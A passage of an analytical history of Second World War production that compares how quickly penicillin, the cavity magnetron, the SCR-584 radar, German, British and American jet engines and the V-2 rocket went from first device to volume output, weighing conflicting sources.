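Penicillin's doubling time of 1.9 months was far shorter than the 7 to 9 months of American aircraft production at its fastest. But penicillin production started from a very low base, with the entire 1943 output weighing about 29 pounds. At the same purity, the 1944 output would have weighed about a tonne. Once the industry was making penicillin by the tonne, its doubling time lengthened to about six months.

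Scattered monthly figures show when the climb happened.

| Month | US output (billion units) |
|---|---|
| May 1943 | 0.4 |
| June 1943 | 0.425 |
| March 1944 | 40 |
| April 1944 | 75 |
| May 1944 | 100 |
| June 1945 | 646 |

The figures for June 1943 and March 1944 come from *U.S. increases penicillin production* (1945), a wartime photograph caption in the Dutch archive Oorlogsbronnen. Those for April and May follow from Time's report that May 1944 output was 100 billion units, a third more than in April and 250 times the output of a year before. The two sources agree closely for mid-1943. Short's figure of nine billion units a week in October 1943 does not fit, since three weeks at that rate would have exceeded the total for the year.

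The June 1945 figure is the least reliable. Historydraft's *Over 646 billion units per year were being produced* presents it as a yearly rate, but the United States had already made two and a half times as much in 1944. It makes sense as a monthly figure, because output in 1945 averaged between 570 and 590 billion units a month.

If 646 billion units a month was close to the wartime peak, penicillin reached volume when monthly output passed about 323 billion, half that figure. At most 300 billion of the 1944 total was made in the first five months, so output averaged about 200 billion a month from June to December. A steady rise from 100 billion in May that produced this average would have reached around 300 billion in December. Penicillin therefore reached volume at about the end of 1944.

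Better moulds and broth explain only part of the growth. Coghill told chemists in June 1944 that his laboratory's methods had sped up production 150-fold, but he was judging his own laboratory. The strength of the broth gives a rough check. At the concentrations that Time reported, a million units took 10 to 30 litres of broth, compared with 210 litres at the start. That is a 7- to 21-fold improvement, but output rose 250-fold in the year to May 1944. The remaining 12- to 36-fold increase must have come from larger plants, faster production and smaller losses in purification. For example, growing the mould in tanks cut its minimum cycle from six days to three. Some of the improvement in yield also came before May 1943, so the plants contributed even more than this estimate suggests.

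Costello states that by 1945 a million units took only half a litre of broth. This is hard to believe as an industry average, because it would mean that yields rose another 20- to 60-fold in about a year while output only quadrupled. The figure may describe the best results of the time.

### The five dates

| Date | Penicillin |
|---|---|
| First working device | May 1940, in Oxford's tests on mice |
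| Decision to mass-produce | December 1941, when four firms committed research staff; 1943 for the War Production Board's programme |
| First production unit | During 1943 by surface culture; 1 March 1944 in Pfizer's deep tanks |
| Design freeze | None |
| Volume | About the end of 1944 |

Penicillin took about 36 months to reach volume production, counting from the firms' agreement in December 1941. That is longer than Liberty ships took and close to the 33 months for the B-24 at Willow Run. Counting from mid-1943, when the War Production Board was organising the programme, it took only about 18 months. The 1941 date is more comparable to the date of an aircraft order, because the firms had accepted the job even though they could not yet do it. But they had promised research and a kilogram of the drug, not factories, so the 36 months include a period when nobody had ordered mass production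 in the ordinary sense.

The lack of a design freeze did less harm in penicillin production than in aircraft production, because a manufacturer could put a better mould or a richer broth into its existing tanks. It still had to learn how the new strain behaved, but it did not have to rebuild the plant.

### Britain

British firms had Fleming's mould and Oxford's results before the Americans did. Boots, one of the producers, built an incubator for huge numbers of milk bottles, each holding a few centimetres of broth. Gordon Hobday, a research director at Boots, recalled that the method was obviously inefficient, but that deep tanks were expensive to develop and the wartime government could not afford a new factory. Air raids and shortages of workers and raw materials also held production back, according to *Alexander Fleming*.

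According to Hansard (1944), a minister told Parliament in February 1944 that experts from Imperial Chemical Industries and Glaxo were in the United States studying penicillin production. Pfizer's Brooklyn plant opened a few weeks later. Most British manufacturers did not move to deep tanks until after the war. In mid-1944, Time reported that the United States was making 95 percent of the world's penicillin. If that share held in May, when American plants made 100 billion units, all other countries together made about 5 billion that month. American pharmacies began selling the drug in March 1945 and British ones in June 1946.

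The comparison cannot isolate the effect of deep fermentation, because Britain also had less money, labour and material to spare, and these shortages might have stalled a British tank programme too. It does show that having the mould and the science early was not enough to produce the drug in quantity. Australia began later and gained from visiting American plants. Staff from its state-owned serum laboratory went there in September 1943, and by March 1944, about six months later, army doctors in Melbourne were testing the laboratory's penicillin, although the army's first trials covered only 141 patients.

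## The cavity magnetron and microwave radar

Radar locates ships and aircraft by sending out radio waves and detecting their echoes. It needs a narrow beam to aim a gun or find a submarine, and an aerial produces a narrow beam only if it is much wider than the wavelength. The US Army's SCR-268 radar used waves about 1.5 metres long and needed an aerial several metres across, according to Military Wiki. Its successor, the SCR-584, used waves of about 10 centimetres. FortWiki's *SCR 584* lists a six-foot dish and a beam four degrees wide. Because beam width depends on the ratio of wavelength to dish width, the SCR-268 would have needed a dish 80 to 90 feet across to produce a beam that narrow.

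Microwave radar needed a strong transmitter because very little of the transmitted energy comes back from a distant target. Valves (vacuum tubes) for short waves had to be small, and small valves burned up at high power. The cavity magnetron can produce short waves at high power without burning up. It is a copper block with a hot electrode, the cathode, running down the middle and a ring of round cavities cut around it. A high voltage pulls electrons from the cathode towards the copper, and a magnet bends their paths so that they circle past the mouths of the cavities. This sets up an electrical oscillation in each cavity, at a frequency fixed mainly by the cavity's diameter. A small loop of wire leads the energy out, and the copper carries away the heat.

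### From Birmingham to Bell Laboratories

Albert Hull of the American company General Electric built the first magnetron in 1916. Engineers in at least 12 countries had studied the device by 1939, according to *The magnetron and the beginnings of the microwave age* (Brittain, 1985). Practical versions produced only about 10 watts, according to a lecture hosted by the IET, a British engineering institution. John Randall and Henry Boot at the University of Birmingham had the idea of building the cavities into the tube itself. They had a design on paper in November 1939 and ran the first tube on 21 February 1940. It produced about 400 watts at a wavelength of 9.8 centimetres, according to Brittain, or 500 watts according to Wireless World's *Radar Technique* (1946).

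The Birmingham tube was a laboratory device whose end plates were sealed with wax. Engineers at Britain's General Electric Company (GEC), a separate firm from the American one, turned it into something a factory could make. They shortened it to fit between the poles of a permanent magnet and replaced the wax with a gold-ring seal they already used. They also adopted a larger cathode with an oxide coating, which French engineers had developed. They used the cylinder of a Colt revolver as a guide for drilling the holes in their first six-cavity block. By June 1940 GEC had a sealed tube that produced 10-kilowatt pulses.

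In August a British mission led by the scientist Henry Tizard took an eight-cavity version to North America. The mission demonstrated it on 6 October at Bell Telephone Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone company. It gave about five times the power of the tubes that American engineers had planned for a new radar, at four times the frequency. Within six weeks, Bell had made several copies. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) set up its Radiation Laboratory that autumn to develop microwave radar. Western Electric, the telephone company's manufacturing arm, and Raytheon, a much smaller firm near Boston, took on production.

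Having a tube to copy did not guarantee this speed. German engineers learned of the British design from a captured set, but they developed their own versions too late for more than experimental use, according to *Velocity Modulated Tubes*, a tube collection's catalogue.

### Cutting cavities in copper

Machinists had to cut the copper block to within half a thousandth of an inch. Pure copper worked best electrically but was hard to machine quickly and accurately. British manufacturers solved this by adding 0.5 to 1 percent tellurium. They still had to machine every block, and in 1941 the two British makers, GEC and British Thomson-Houston (BTH), produced only about 2,000 tubes of their two main types.

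Raytheon also began by machining its magnetrons. A master machinist needed a week to finish one tube, according to *Percy Spencer and His Itch to Know* (Murray, 1958), a magazine profile of the engineer who ran the company's tube division. At that rate, making 100 tubes a day would have taken 600 master machinists working six-day weeks.

Spencer replaced blocks carved from solid metal with stacks of thin cross-sections. A semi-skilled worker could operate the machine that stamped these from copper sheets, with the cavities already cut out. Workers alternated them with matching pieces of silver solder and sent the stacks through an oven on a conveyor belt, where the solder melted and joined each stack into one block. Accuracy now depended on the stamping die, which toolmakers had to get right only once, so machinists no longer had to cut every block precisely.

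Murray puts Raytheon's output at 100 magnetrons a day around when the United States entered the war and 2,600 a day after the change. He knew Spencer, who is probably the source of both figures, but he was writing 13 years after the war. *Velocity Modulated Tubes* gives 2,400 a day. It also claims Raytheon reached this rate within a few months of seeing the British design, which cannot be right if output was still about 100 a day a year later.

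Either figure is more likely to be a peak than an average. A plant that made 2,600 tubes a day, six days a week, would have produced about 800,000 in a year, while British factories made 200,000 in the whole war. The new method also does not explain the entire 26-fold rise, because Spencer's division grew from 15 employees to more than 5,000 between 1939 and 1945. But it let him use workers without a machinist's training, and he could never have hired thousands of master machinists.

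### Strapping

Early magnetrons could slip into the wrong pattern of oscillation, wasting power or transmitting on the wrong frequency, and better machining could not prevent this. In the correct pattern, neighbouring copper segments between the cavities carry opposite charges at any instant, but the cavities can also oscillate in other patterns at slightly different frequencies. James Sayers, a British physicist, proposed connecting alternate segments with short metal straps, which forced them to carry the same charge. This raised efficiency from 10–15 percent to 35–50 percent.

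At the end of 1941, the strapped CV56 began to replace the Royal Navy's first production magnetron, raising pulse power from about 10 to about 100 kilowatts. If the general efficiency figures apply to these two tubes, the straps multiplied the output by 2.3 to 5, so the rest of the radar had to supply two to four times as much power as before.

Strapping was therefore a large engineering change for the radar but required little change at the tube factory. Workers still made the same kind of block and then added a few connections at each end. The straps also helped production, because workers could adjust a tube's frequency by bending them slightly. The change came early, when British factories had made only a few thousand tubes and had little experience that it could make obsolete.

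### A new tube for a new radar

An ordinary valve could do many jobs, but a radar generally needed its own type of magnetron, according to Ingenium's *Magnetron*, a Canadian museum's record of a Raytheon tube. The cavities fixed the frequency, so a radar on a different wavelength needed a different block. A block for 3-centimetre waves had smaller cavities and usually about twice as many. Magnetrons also varied in power, type of magnet and connection to the aerial. Even for a single radar, manufacturers sorted finished tubes into several frequency bands, each with its own type number.

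The rule had many exceptions. Brittain counts more than 20 types of magnetron developed during the war and more than 100 radar systems from the Radiation Laboratory alone, so several radars must often have used the same type of tube. The count of types depends on whether it includes frequency variants. Later in the war, manufacturers reduced the variety by making tunable magnetrons, two of which could replace a whole family of fixed-frequency tubes.

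Western Electric designed the 725A, a 3-centimetre tube that became a standard, to fit the same socket as its predecessor, the Westinghouse 2J21. The 2J21 had no straps and gave about 15 kilowatts at an efficiency below 15 percent. The 725A added straps and a longer-lived cathode, and gave 50 kilowatts or more at up to 50 percent efficiency.

Harvard University's catalogue entry for one of these tubes, *cavity magnetron*, gives the total made as over 300,000. *Velocity Modulated Tubes* gives two wartime figures, more than 250,000 and almost 300,000. Neither source cites factory records for its figures. A total of 300,000 is credible. British firms already had the design by mid-1943, so production probably began around the start of that year. Making 300,000 by August 1945 would have taken about 360 a day, far below Raytheon's peak for all types. The wartime total was most likely between 250,000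 and 300,000, and the Harvard figure could be correct if it includes tubes made after the war.

### One complete radar: the SCR-584

Besides a magnetron, a radar set needed a receiver, a dish, motors to turn it, displays and a power supply. The simplest microwave sets took little time to develop. The Royal Navy began trials of its Type 271 aboard the warship *Orchis* in March 1941, 13 months after the first Birmingham magnetron.

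The SCR-584 had a harder job because it had to follow an aircraft by itself and continuously send the position to an anti-aircraft gun's aiming computer. The Science Museum Group's *Aerial assembly and pedestal from SCR 584 tracking radar, c.1944* explains that the beam pointed slightly to one side of the dish's axis and rotated around it. If the aircraft was off the axis, its echo grew and faded with each rotation, and the timing of these changes showed which way the dish had to move. Motors then turned the dish until the echo was steady.

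The US Army Signal Corps, which bought the army's radar, formally proposed a replacement for the SCR-268 in January 1941. The Radiation Laboratory's prototype first tracked an aircraft accurately on 31 May, according to doc.surf's *scr 584 radar*. The production order probably followed in the first half of 1942. Chrysler, which made the mounting that turned the dish, shipped its first two units in December 1942. By comparison, Packard had taken 11 months to go from contract to first engine.

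General Electric and Westinghouse were the main contractors. The "Radar" line in *Chrysler Shipments of War Products*, a company table of monthly deliveries, almost certainly refers to the SCR-584's mounting.

| Month | Units shipped by Chrysler |
|---|---|
| December 1942 | 2 |
| April 1943 | 2 |
| May 1943 | 60 |
| June 1943 | 151 |
| October 1943 | 208 |
| March 1944 (peak) | 245 |
| May 1944 (last) | 12 |

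The mounting reached volume, or half of its peak monthly output (about 123 units), in June 1943, six months after the first unit. Nearly all of the growth came in May and June. Chrysler shipped 2,098 mountings in total, which rules out FortWiki's figure of 3,825 complete sets. FortWiki lists 1,275 sets for each of three companies and may have counted the same sets three times. Other accounts give a total of about 1,700 sets, which would leave some mountings as spares.

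### What held the radar back

The first operational set arrived in May 1943, but front-line troops did not receive the radar until early 1944. It went into action at Anzio, according to Carl's *Camp Evans-developed radar key at Anzio, Italy* (2004). By the end of January 1944, Chrysler had already shipped 70 percent of the mountings it would ever make.

The encyclopedia article *SCR 584 radar* attributes the delay to "bureaucratic problems". InfoAge's *Radio Set SCR-584* (1943), a museum's copy of the Signal Corps laboratory's secret progress report for that August, points to engineering problems as well. The first production sets from General Electric and Westinghouse were still undergoing design-approval tests at Camp Davis. Chrysler had shipped 367 mountings by the end of July, so the companies were building the radar in quantity before the army had approved it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's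 *U.S. Radar* (1943), a list dated 1 August, nevertheless included the SCR-584 without the mark for sets due later in the year.

One fault illustrates the difficulty of a system with many parts. Investigators from the Radiation Laboratory found that a valve in the receiver was producing an unwanted oscillation, which later circuits that helped steer the dish then amplified. A cheap resistor and a rerouted wire fixed the fault, but finding it meant testing the circuits together. The laboratory also recommended sending one new set from each main contractor to Camp Davis every month until November, to check that later sets performed as well as the first.

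Changes in the army's requirements added more work. The Signal Corps revised the radar's specification in December 1942, the month Chrysler shipped its first units. By August 1943 the laboratory was planning a more mobile version, the SCR-784, but the components and their housing weighed about 5,900 pounds, too much for the intended trailer. The laboratory was also waiting for a power unit before starting a 5,000-hour endurance test. At the planned eight hours a day, the test would have lasted until about May 1945, a year after Chrysler's last shipment.

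The progress report mentions no shortage of magnetrons. At the end of 1941 Raytheon was making 100 a day, so three days' output would have covered the SCR-584's busiest month, though other radars also needed tubes and many went to spares. The SCR-584 needed better magnetrons than the sample Tizard's mission brought over, because its 250-kilowatt pulses were 25 times as powerful. The report does not cover crew training, which may also have contributed to the gap between May 1943 and early 1944.

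### Tube and set compared

| Date | Cavity magnetron | SCR-584 radar |
|---|---|---|
| First working device | 21 February 1940 | 31 May 1941 |
| Decision to mass-produce | Second half of 1940 | Probably first half of 1942 |
| First production unit | August 1940, at GEC | December 1942 for the mounting; May 1943 for the first operational set |
| Design freeze | None; strapping from late 1941, then new types | None by August 1943 |
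| Volume | After December 1941 | June 1943 for the mounting; probably later in 1943 for complete sets |

The mounting took 12 to 17 months to go from the probable order to volume production, and complete sets took somewhat longer. That is no slower than the Liberty ship. However, the order came at least 12 months after the Signal Corps' proposal if it was placed in January 1942, and at least 17 months after if it was placed later than May.

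The date when the magnetron reached volume production is harder to interpret. Volume here means 1,300 a day, half of Raytheon's peak of 2,600, which Raytheon reached only some time after December 1941. This makes the magnetron look slow, even though GEC delivered it within six months of the first experiment, because Spencer's stamping method raised the peak so much. But the tube was available in useful numbers for the first microwave radars during 1941, when the SCR-584 was still a prototype.

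The magnetron scaled up faster partly because most of the work of making it was familiar, even though the principle was new. GEC and Raytheon already knew how to make cathodes, pump out air and seal metal to glass. Invention & Technology's *The Greatest Discovery Since Fire* attributes Raytheon's success largely to Spencer's skill with vacuum tubes. Like Pfizer with its fermentation tanks, these firms had a head start. Such head starts make novel technologies as a group look quicker to scale up than they would otherwise be.

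The magnetron's small size also made it easier to scale up. A worker could test each one on its own and discard it if it failed, and Spencer could change how his factory made the copper block without requiring changes elsewhere, as long as the finished tube still fitted its socket. By contrast, General Electric and Westinghouse had to make several hundred valves, motors and circuits work together in one trailer, where a fault in the receiver could throw off the dish's aim.

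## Jet engines in Germany, Britain and the United States

German firms built almost 6,500 jet engines during the Second World War and British firms 745, according to Budrass (2018), in *The hun is not always ahead of us in secret weapons*. American firms built 296, according to Mortimer, in *Thesis on the development of the jet engine*. Engineers in Britain and Germany first ran jet engines within months of each other in 1937, and the Americans worked from a British design. Germany put its main engine into mass production although it needed an overhaul after about 25 hours of flying, while Britain and the United States mostly kept improving theirs.

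### How a turbojet works

A piston engine compresses air, burns fuel in it and pushes out the exhaust, one step after another in the same cylinder. A turbojet does all three at once in different parts of a tube. Spinning blades in a compressor at the front force air into combustion chambers, where fuel burns continuously. The hot gas expands and rushes out of the back, which pushes the aircraft forward. On its way out, the gas turns a turbine, a ring of blades that drives the compressor through a shared shaft.

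Engineers wanted the turbojet for its speed. Propellers lose efficiency at very high speeds, while a turbojet becomes more efficient because the aircraft's motion helps to compress the air.

The turbine blades were the hardest part to make. The shaft of the Jumo 004, Germany's most-produced jet engine, turned 8,700 times a minute, according to the Deutsches Museum. Spinning that fast pulls each blade outwards with great force, and the exhaust keeps the blade hot the whole time, whereas a cylinder in a piston engine takes in cool air every cycle. Ordinary steel slowly stretches under these conditions until the blade scrapes the casing or breaks. Alloys rich in nickel stay strong at much higher temperatures, but nickel was scarce in wartime Germany.

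### One patent and several inventors

Frank Whittle, a young Royal Air Force officer, applied for a patent on a turbojet in January 1930. The patent became public in 1931, and the German Trade Commission in London bought copies and passed them to German research institutes and manufacturers, according to the University of Cambridge's *A Simplified Chronology of Early Turbojet Development*. In the mid-1930s Hans von Ohain, a physicist at Göttingen, and Herbert Wagner of the Junkers company began work on turbojets. Mortimer suspects that von Ohain's colleagues had discussed Whittle's patent, but offers no direct evidence. An American had reached a similar idea by 1935, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Great Jet Engine Race . . . And How We Lost* (1982), though American firms began developing turbojets much later.

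Whittle first ran his engine in April 1937. Von Ohain dated his own first tests to March of that year, but Ernst Heinkel, the aircraft maker who employed him, dated them to September. Heinkel's company flew the first jet aircraft in August 1939, and a British one followed in May 1941.

### Designing out the scarce metals

Junkers began developing the Jumo 004 in 1939 under the engineer Anselm Franz. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Junkers Jumo 004 Turbojet* gives 1937 as the start, possibly because it counts Wagner's earlier work. The first engine ran on a test stand in October 1940 and flew in March 1942, mounted on a propeller-driven Messerschmitt.

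These early engines, the 004A model, used more nickel, cobalt and molybdenum than Germany could spare for mass production, according to Fandom's *Junkers Jumo 004*. Soon after the first run, Junkers therefore began designing the 004B, which needed very little of these metals. Franz's team made the combustion chambers and other hot parts from mild steel with a protective aluminium coating. For the turbine blades they used Tinidur, an alloy with 30 percent nickel, and later Cromadur, a nickel-free alloy of iron, manganese and chromium.

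Neither alloy resisted heat as well as Nimonic, the nickel alloy that British engineers used. Junkers compensated by making the blades hollow and blowing cooler air from the compressor through them. The 004B weighed 100 kilograms less than the 004A and was easier to build. It passed several 100-hour tests in 1943, Fandom reports, but in service its blades lasted only 25 to 36 hours.

### The Jumo 004 from order to volume

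On 25 May 1943 Erhard Milch, who was in charge of German aircraft procurement, decided to mass-produce the 004B. His head of engine development told the meeting that it was "technically more mature than any aero-engine". Late that year the turbine rotor developed a dangerous vibration. Regular pulses at the frequency at which a rotor vibrates most easily can make the vibration grow until the metal breaks. Junkers solved the problem by consulting Max Bentele, who worked on Heinkel's rival jet engine.

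Budrass calls the vibration the last major design problem, but the US Strategic Bombing Survey's *Aircraft Division Industry Report* (1947) lists other problems. It found that the engine was not ready for line production until June 1944, and that its starter and fuel regulator were unreliable even then. Pilots who opened the throttle too quickly could stop the engine or burn it out.

Vibration and the need to retool a large part of Junkers' works both contributed to the 13-month delay between the decision and line production. Budrass adds that Albert Speer, the armaments minister, withheld resources from the Messerschmitt 262, the jet fighter that used the engine, to weaken Milch and win control of aircraft production.

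Junkers began delivering production engines before it had fixed the faults. Pride's *Junkers Jumo 004 B4*, which reproduces a label from the US National Air and Space Museum, dates the first deliveries to mid-1943. Junkers built 234 more engines in the second quarter of 1944, most of them probably before the engine was ready for the production line.

| Period | Jumo 004 engines | Average per month |
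|---|---|---|
| April–June 1944 | 234 | 78 |
| July–September 1944 | 894 | 298 |
| October 1944–April 1945 | Up to about 4,800 | Up to about 690 |

The figures for the last period are what remains after subtracting earlier output from a Junkers total of nearly 6,000 engines, the number on the museum label. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's figure of "more than 5,000" is consistent with this total. So is Budrass's total of almost 6,500 for all German jet engines, which would leave around 500 for other models such as the BMW 003. Mortimer writes that Britain's 745 engines were one-ninth of the combined output of BMW and Junkers, which implies about 6,700 German engines, close to Budrass's total.

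Junkers' jet engine output nearly quadrupled between the second and third quarters of 1944, doubling about every 1.6 months, though it started from fewer than 100 engines a month. Junkers also had workers to spare, because the Luftwaffe, the German air force, was giving up bombers in favour of fighters. Junkers lost contracts worth almost 1.6 billion marks in the middle two quarters of 1944, and it put most of its workers on the jet engine.

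From the end of September 1944, Junkers also made the engine in tunnels near Nordhausen, next to the V-2 rocket factory. Both factories used the forced labour of concentration-camp prisoners. The tunnels produced about 2,400 engines, roughly half of what Junkers built after September. The move at first seriously reduced the company's engine output, according to the US Strategic Bombing Survey, but by December its output of all engine types was the highest it had ever been.

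The volume date is an estimate because it isn't based on monthly figures. If output averaged nearly 700 a month in the last period, half its peak was at least about 350 a month. Output averaged 298 a month in the third quarter and was rising, so Junkers probably passed half its peak between September and December 1944.

| Date | Jumo 004 |
|---|---|
| First working device | October 1940, on a test stand |
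| Decision to mass-produce | 25 May 1943 |
| First production unit | Mid-1943 |
| Design freeze | In effect June 1944, when the engine was ready for line production |
| Volume | Between September and December 1944 |

The Junkers engine reached volume production 16 to 19 months after the Air Ministry's decision, slightly less time than the Liberty ship took. But the ministry made that decision 31 months after the engine first ran, when Junkers had already done most of the redesign. Counted from the first run in October 1940, reaching volume took about four years.

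Germany also had trouble with piston engines, which worked on known principles. In 1941 it began building a huge plant in Vienna, the Ostmark works, to make the Daimler-Benz DB 603. The plant delivered its first engine in May 1943 and only about 3,000 by the end of the war, partly because of design problems. At least one conventional engine was therefore no faster to produce than the jet, despite the jet's new principle.

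In a report for the third quarter of 1944, Junkers calculated that it could make up to 5,000 jet engines a month by September 1945. By comparison, Daimler-Benz's main plant at Genshagen never made more than 1,211 piston engines in a month. Budrass cites the forecast as a sign that the jet engine was well suited to mass production. But Junkers wrote the report around January 1945, when German transport was already collapsing and aircraft factories could not get parts, so the forecast reflects the company's hopes rather than what it could have produced.

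### Labour, price and service life

Giffard (2016), in *Making Jet Engines in World War II*, argues that Germany built jet engines largely because they were cheaper than piston engines. Russell's review of the book, which has the same title, reports the labour figures behind this claim. A Jumo 004 took 700 hours to make and a piston engine 3,000, although by the end of the war certain BMW piston engines took only 1,250. At the ordinary German wage of one mark an hour, the labour cost about 700 marks for a jet engine and 1,250 to 3,000 for a piston engine. These sums leave out materials and tools, and they are hypothetical for the engines that prisoners made.

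Giffard compared the jet with bomber engines because German industry was no longer making high-powered piston engines for fighters. Bomber engines may take more work to build than fighter engines, which would make the jet's advantage look larger than it was.

The labour saving was also smaller per aircraft, because the Messerschmitt 262 needed two engines. Together they took 1,400 hours, more than the BMW piston engine that needed the least labour. According to Giffard, about a third of the Jumo engines never entered service. Russell blames poor quality, although the collapse of German transport and fuel supply probably also kept some good engines out of use. If a third were wasted, each pair in service took about 2,100 hours of labour, which is still less than 3,000 but more than the most efficiently built piston engines needed.

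The German Jumo 004 needed an overhaul after 25 hours, compared with 150 for the Welland, the first British production jet engine. The Luftwaffe could accept this because its aircraft did not last long. A 1942 survey found that a Messerschmitt 109 on the Eastern Front was in service for an average of 65 hours before it was lost or damaged beyond repair, and a Focke-Wulf 190 on the Western Front for only 25. The Air Ministry then still required engines to run for 100 hours between overhauls. Many engines were lost with their aircraft long before that, so part of the work that made them durable was wasted.

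After the survey the Luftwaffe relaxed its quality standards for all aircraft and engines, which let factories use scrap aluminium and less skilled workers. Budrass argues that without this change the nickel-free turbine would probably have failed. He also says squadrons had more than enough spare Jumo engines to replace each one every 25 hours. The US Strategic Bombing Survey found that spare parts, especially turbine blades, were scarce because they went first to new engines. Both may be right, since giving priority to complete engines would leave squadrons with plenty of engines but few blades to repair them.

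### Britain: Power Jets, Rover and Rolls-Royce

Britain decided to produce jet engines in February 1940, more than three years before Germany and 15 months before the first British jet aircraft flew. Whittle's company, Power Jets, designed the engine, the W.2B, that year, but had not finished when Britain ordered it. Power Jets was a small development firm that could not manufacture in quantity, so the car company Rover took on the W.2B at a factory in Barnoldswick, in northern England.

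Power Jets and Rover quarrelled over who should lead. Whittle wanted Power Jets to control development and other companies only to manufacture, but Rover was responsible for both developing and building the W.2B. Whittle came to believe that industry had stolen the lead from him. Power Jets also put a lot of energy into patent disputes.

Russell, following Giffard, thinks Whittle was wrong about what production required, because designers need to hear quickly from the people who make the parts, and splitting the work between companies would have slowed this feedback. Ford had a similar difficulty with the B-24, whose drawings left out what Consolidated's mechanics knew. Budrass is more sympathetic to Whittle, whose company, Power Jets, had to work with much more powerful companies and could not tell whether they wanted to help it or take over its invention.

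Rolls-Royce replaced Rover in 1943 and produced the W.2B as the Welland. It knew how to develop and manufacture aircraft engines better than Power Jets or Rover did. The government nationalised Power Jets in 1944. Rolls-Royce and the aircraft maker de Havilland then concentrated more on developing better designs than on producing engines in large numbers. Giffard writes that Britain had the resources for many projects, including many that failed, and so ended the war with more and better engines ready for production than Germany had. British engines dominated world production after 1945.

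Budrass doubts that this was a consistent plan. The Ministry of Aircraft Production supported jets only as long as they did not get in the way of piston engines. It assigned the first jet aircraft to a firm with no other crucial war work, and jets still had low priority in 1943. The British effort sped up only after Allied forces had met German jets. On this account, Britain improved its jet engines before building many partly because it did not urgently need them. Its piston engines were already better than Germany's, and it could build enough of them.

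This also explains why British production seems to have grown so slowly. Five years after deciding to produce jet engines, Britain had built 745, fewer than Germany built in the third quarter of 1944 alone. But Britain committed to production before its engine worked, while Germany waited until the 004B was largely designed. The time from order to output therefore reflects when each government placed its order more than how good its engineers were.

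### American production from the British design

British engineers introduced American firms to a practical jet engine in 1941, and General Electric developed the W.2B into its own engine, the I-16. *Frank Whittle's W2B Turbojet* (Jones, 2013) describes General Electric's relationship with Whittle as quite different from Rover's. British and American firms also shared information about heat-resisting alloys, so General Electric did not have to solve the problem of turbine materials alone.

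By 1945 General Electric, Allison and Allis-Chalmers had built only 296 jet engines between them. Packard built far more Merlins, also from a British design, but the Merlin was proven in service, whereas the W.2B was still under development when General Electric received it. The American forces also had huge numbers of good piston-engined aircraft and little reason to replace them with jets that relied on an unfinished engine. Benson (2019), in *Book Reviews*, points out that the United States nevertheless ended the war with a great capacity to make jets. American industry could therefore have built more than the wartime total.

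### Were the German engines a cheap substitute?

Giffard called the German jets "ersatz", or substitute, engines. In her view, Germany had failed to develop faster piston-engined aircraft and was short of materials, fuel and skilled workers. It adopted the jet because it was simpler and cheaper to build, including by prisoners, even though it was less reliable. She repeated the argument in Shells and Pebbles' *Might and Right* (2024), which criticises treating Nazi technology as "wonder weapons". She found that the phrase became common mostly after the war, and it has led historians to assume that the regime wanted quality when it often settled for quantity.

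Budrass, a historian of the German aircraft industry, thinks she underrates a long and serious programme. His best evidence is that Junkers began removing scarce metals from the engine in 1940, when Germany was winning, so the 004B was not a last-minute product of defeat. In February 1939 the Air Ministry planned to spend about 25 million marks (£2.27 million) on jet and rocket engines over the next two years. Power Jets received £1.3 million from the British government between 1939 and the end of 1943. The two sums are only loosely comparable, because the German one was a planned figure and included rockets.

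He also denies that a lack of alternatives forced the decision. By May 1943 German engineers had found a way to fit a more powerful piston engine, the Jumo 213, into an existing fighter, but Milch chose the jet. To fuel it, he switched two synthetic-fuel plants from aviation petrol to diesel, which left less petrol for other aircraft. Giffard replied that the fuel decision was a result of choosing the jet, not a reason for it.

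The US Strategic Bombing Survey partly supports her on the alternatives. It lists the Jumo 213 as one of two piston engines that fell behind schedule because of design problems, and reports that Junkers' piston engine output fell for a year during the changeover. Budrass's alternative existed in 1943, but it was also late and had problems of its own.

Giffard replied in *What is technical success?* (2018) that "ersatz" referred to the engine as a whole, not to its metals. She maintained that the ministry had knowingly given up reliability, performance and even safety to get jets quickly and in quantity. Budrass says that no reliable evidence supports this. He regards the 004B as a remarkable piece of engineering. Giffard compares how much power the engines gave in use, how long they ran and how often they failed, and does not try to judge engineering quality in general.

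Much of the disagreement between Budrass and Giffard is about what counts as success. Budrass is right that the shortage of metals shaped the engine years before the military crisis, and that making it run with almost no nickel took skill. The engine's short life and unreliable fuel control support Giffard's description of what pilots received. The case that shortage was the main reason for choosing the jet in 1943 is weaker, because the men who chose it correctly believed that it would be faster and also expected it to be reliable.

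The effect on output is less disputed. If the Luftwaffe had insisted on engines that lasted 100 hours, Junkers would have needed better alloys or more nickel, and it probably could not have built thousands in 1944. Because the Luftwaffe accepted a 25-hour life, Junkers could start large-scale production of an engine that would not have met British standards for service.

The count of engines exaggerates Germany's lead for the same reason. If two-thirds of nearly 6,000 Jumo engines entered service and each ran for 25 hours before an overhaul, they ran for about 100,000 hours in total. Britain's 745 engines would have run for about 112,000 hours if they had all matched the Welland's 150. Germany's lead of about eight to one in engines built therefore disappears when measured in hours of use before the first overhaul. The real figures were different, because mechanics could overhaul both kinds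 and run them again, and many aircraft would have been lost before their engines reached the limit.

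## The V-2 rocket

The V-2 was a German ballistic missile about 14 metres long that could carry a one-tonne warhead about 250 kilometres. The German army called it the A4, and in 1944 the propaganda ministry renamed it "Vengeance Weapon 2". The engine burned alcohol with liquid oxygen for about a minute and pushed the missile out of the atmosphere. The missile then fell on its target at several times the speed of sound. No country had put a large liquid-fuelled rocket into serial production before.

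Concentration-camp prisoners finished and fitted out the underground factory that made the V-2, and they did most of the assembly work. Thousands of them died there.

### From the proving ground to the first flight

The army's weapons office began studying rockets in 1929, while looking for weapons that the Treaty of Versailles did not forbid. Dornberger, who led the early work as an artillery officer, describes it in *The German V-2*. By late 1932 he had three colleagues at a proving ground near Berlin, including a student named Wernher von Braun. Their first attempt to fire an engine destroyed the test stand.

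In March 1936 Dornberger required a missile that could carry 100 times as much explosive as the Paris Gun of 1918, twice as far, and fit through a railway tunnel. The missile needed 55,000 pounds of thrust, but the group's biggest engine produced 3,300. The engineers also had no instrument that could cut off the engine at exactly the right speed, and many experts believed that a finned body could not fly stably faster than sound.

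The army opened a research station at Peenemünde, on the Baltic coast, in May 1937. Its engineers first tried to launch an A4 on 13 June 1942 and tried again in August, but the guidance failed both times. The third missile flew 190 kilometres on 3 October. On 22 December Speer, the armaments minister, told Dornberger that Hitler had approved production.

### A factory ordered before the missile

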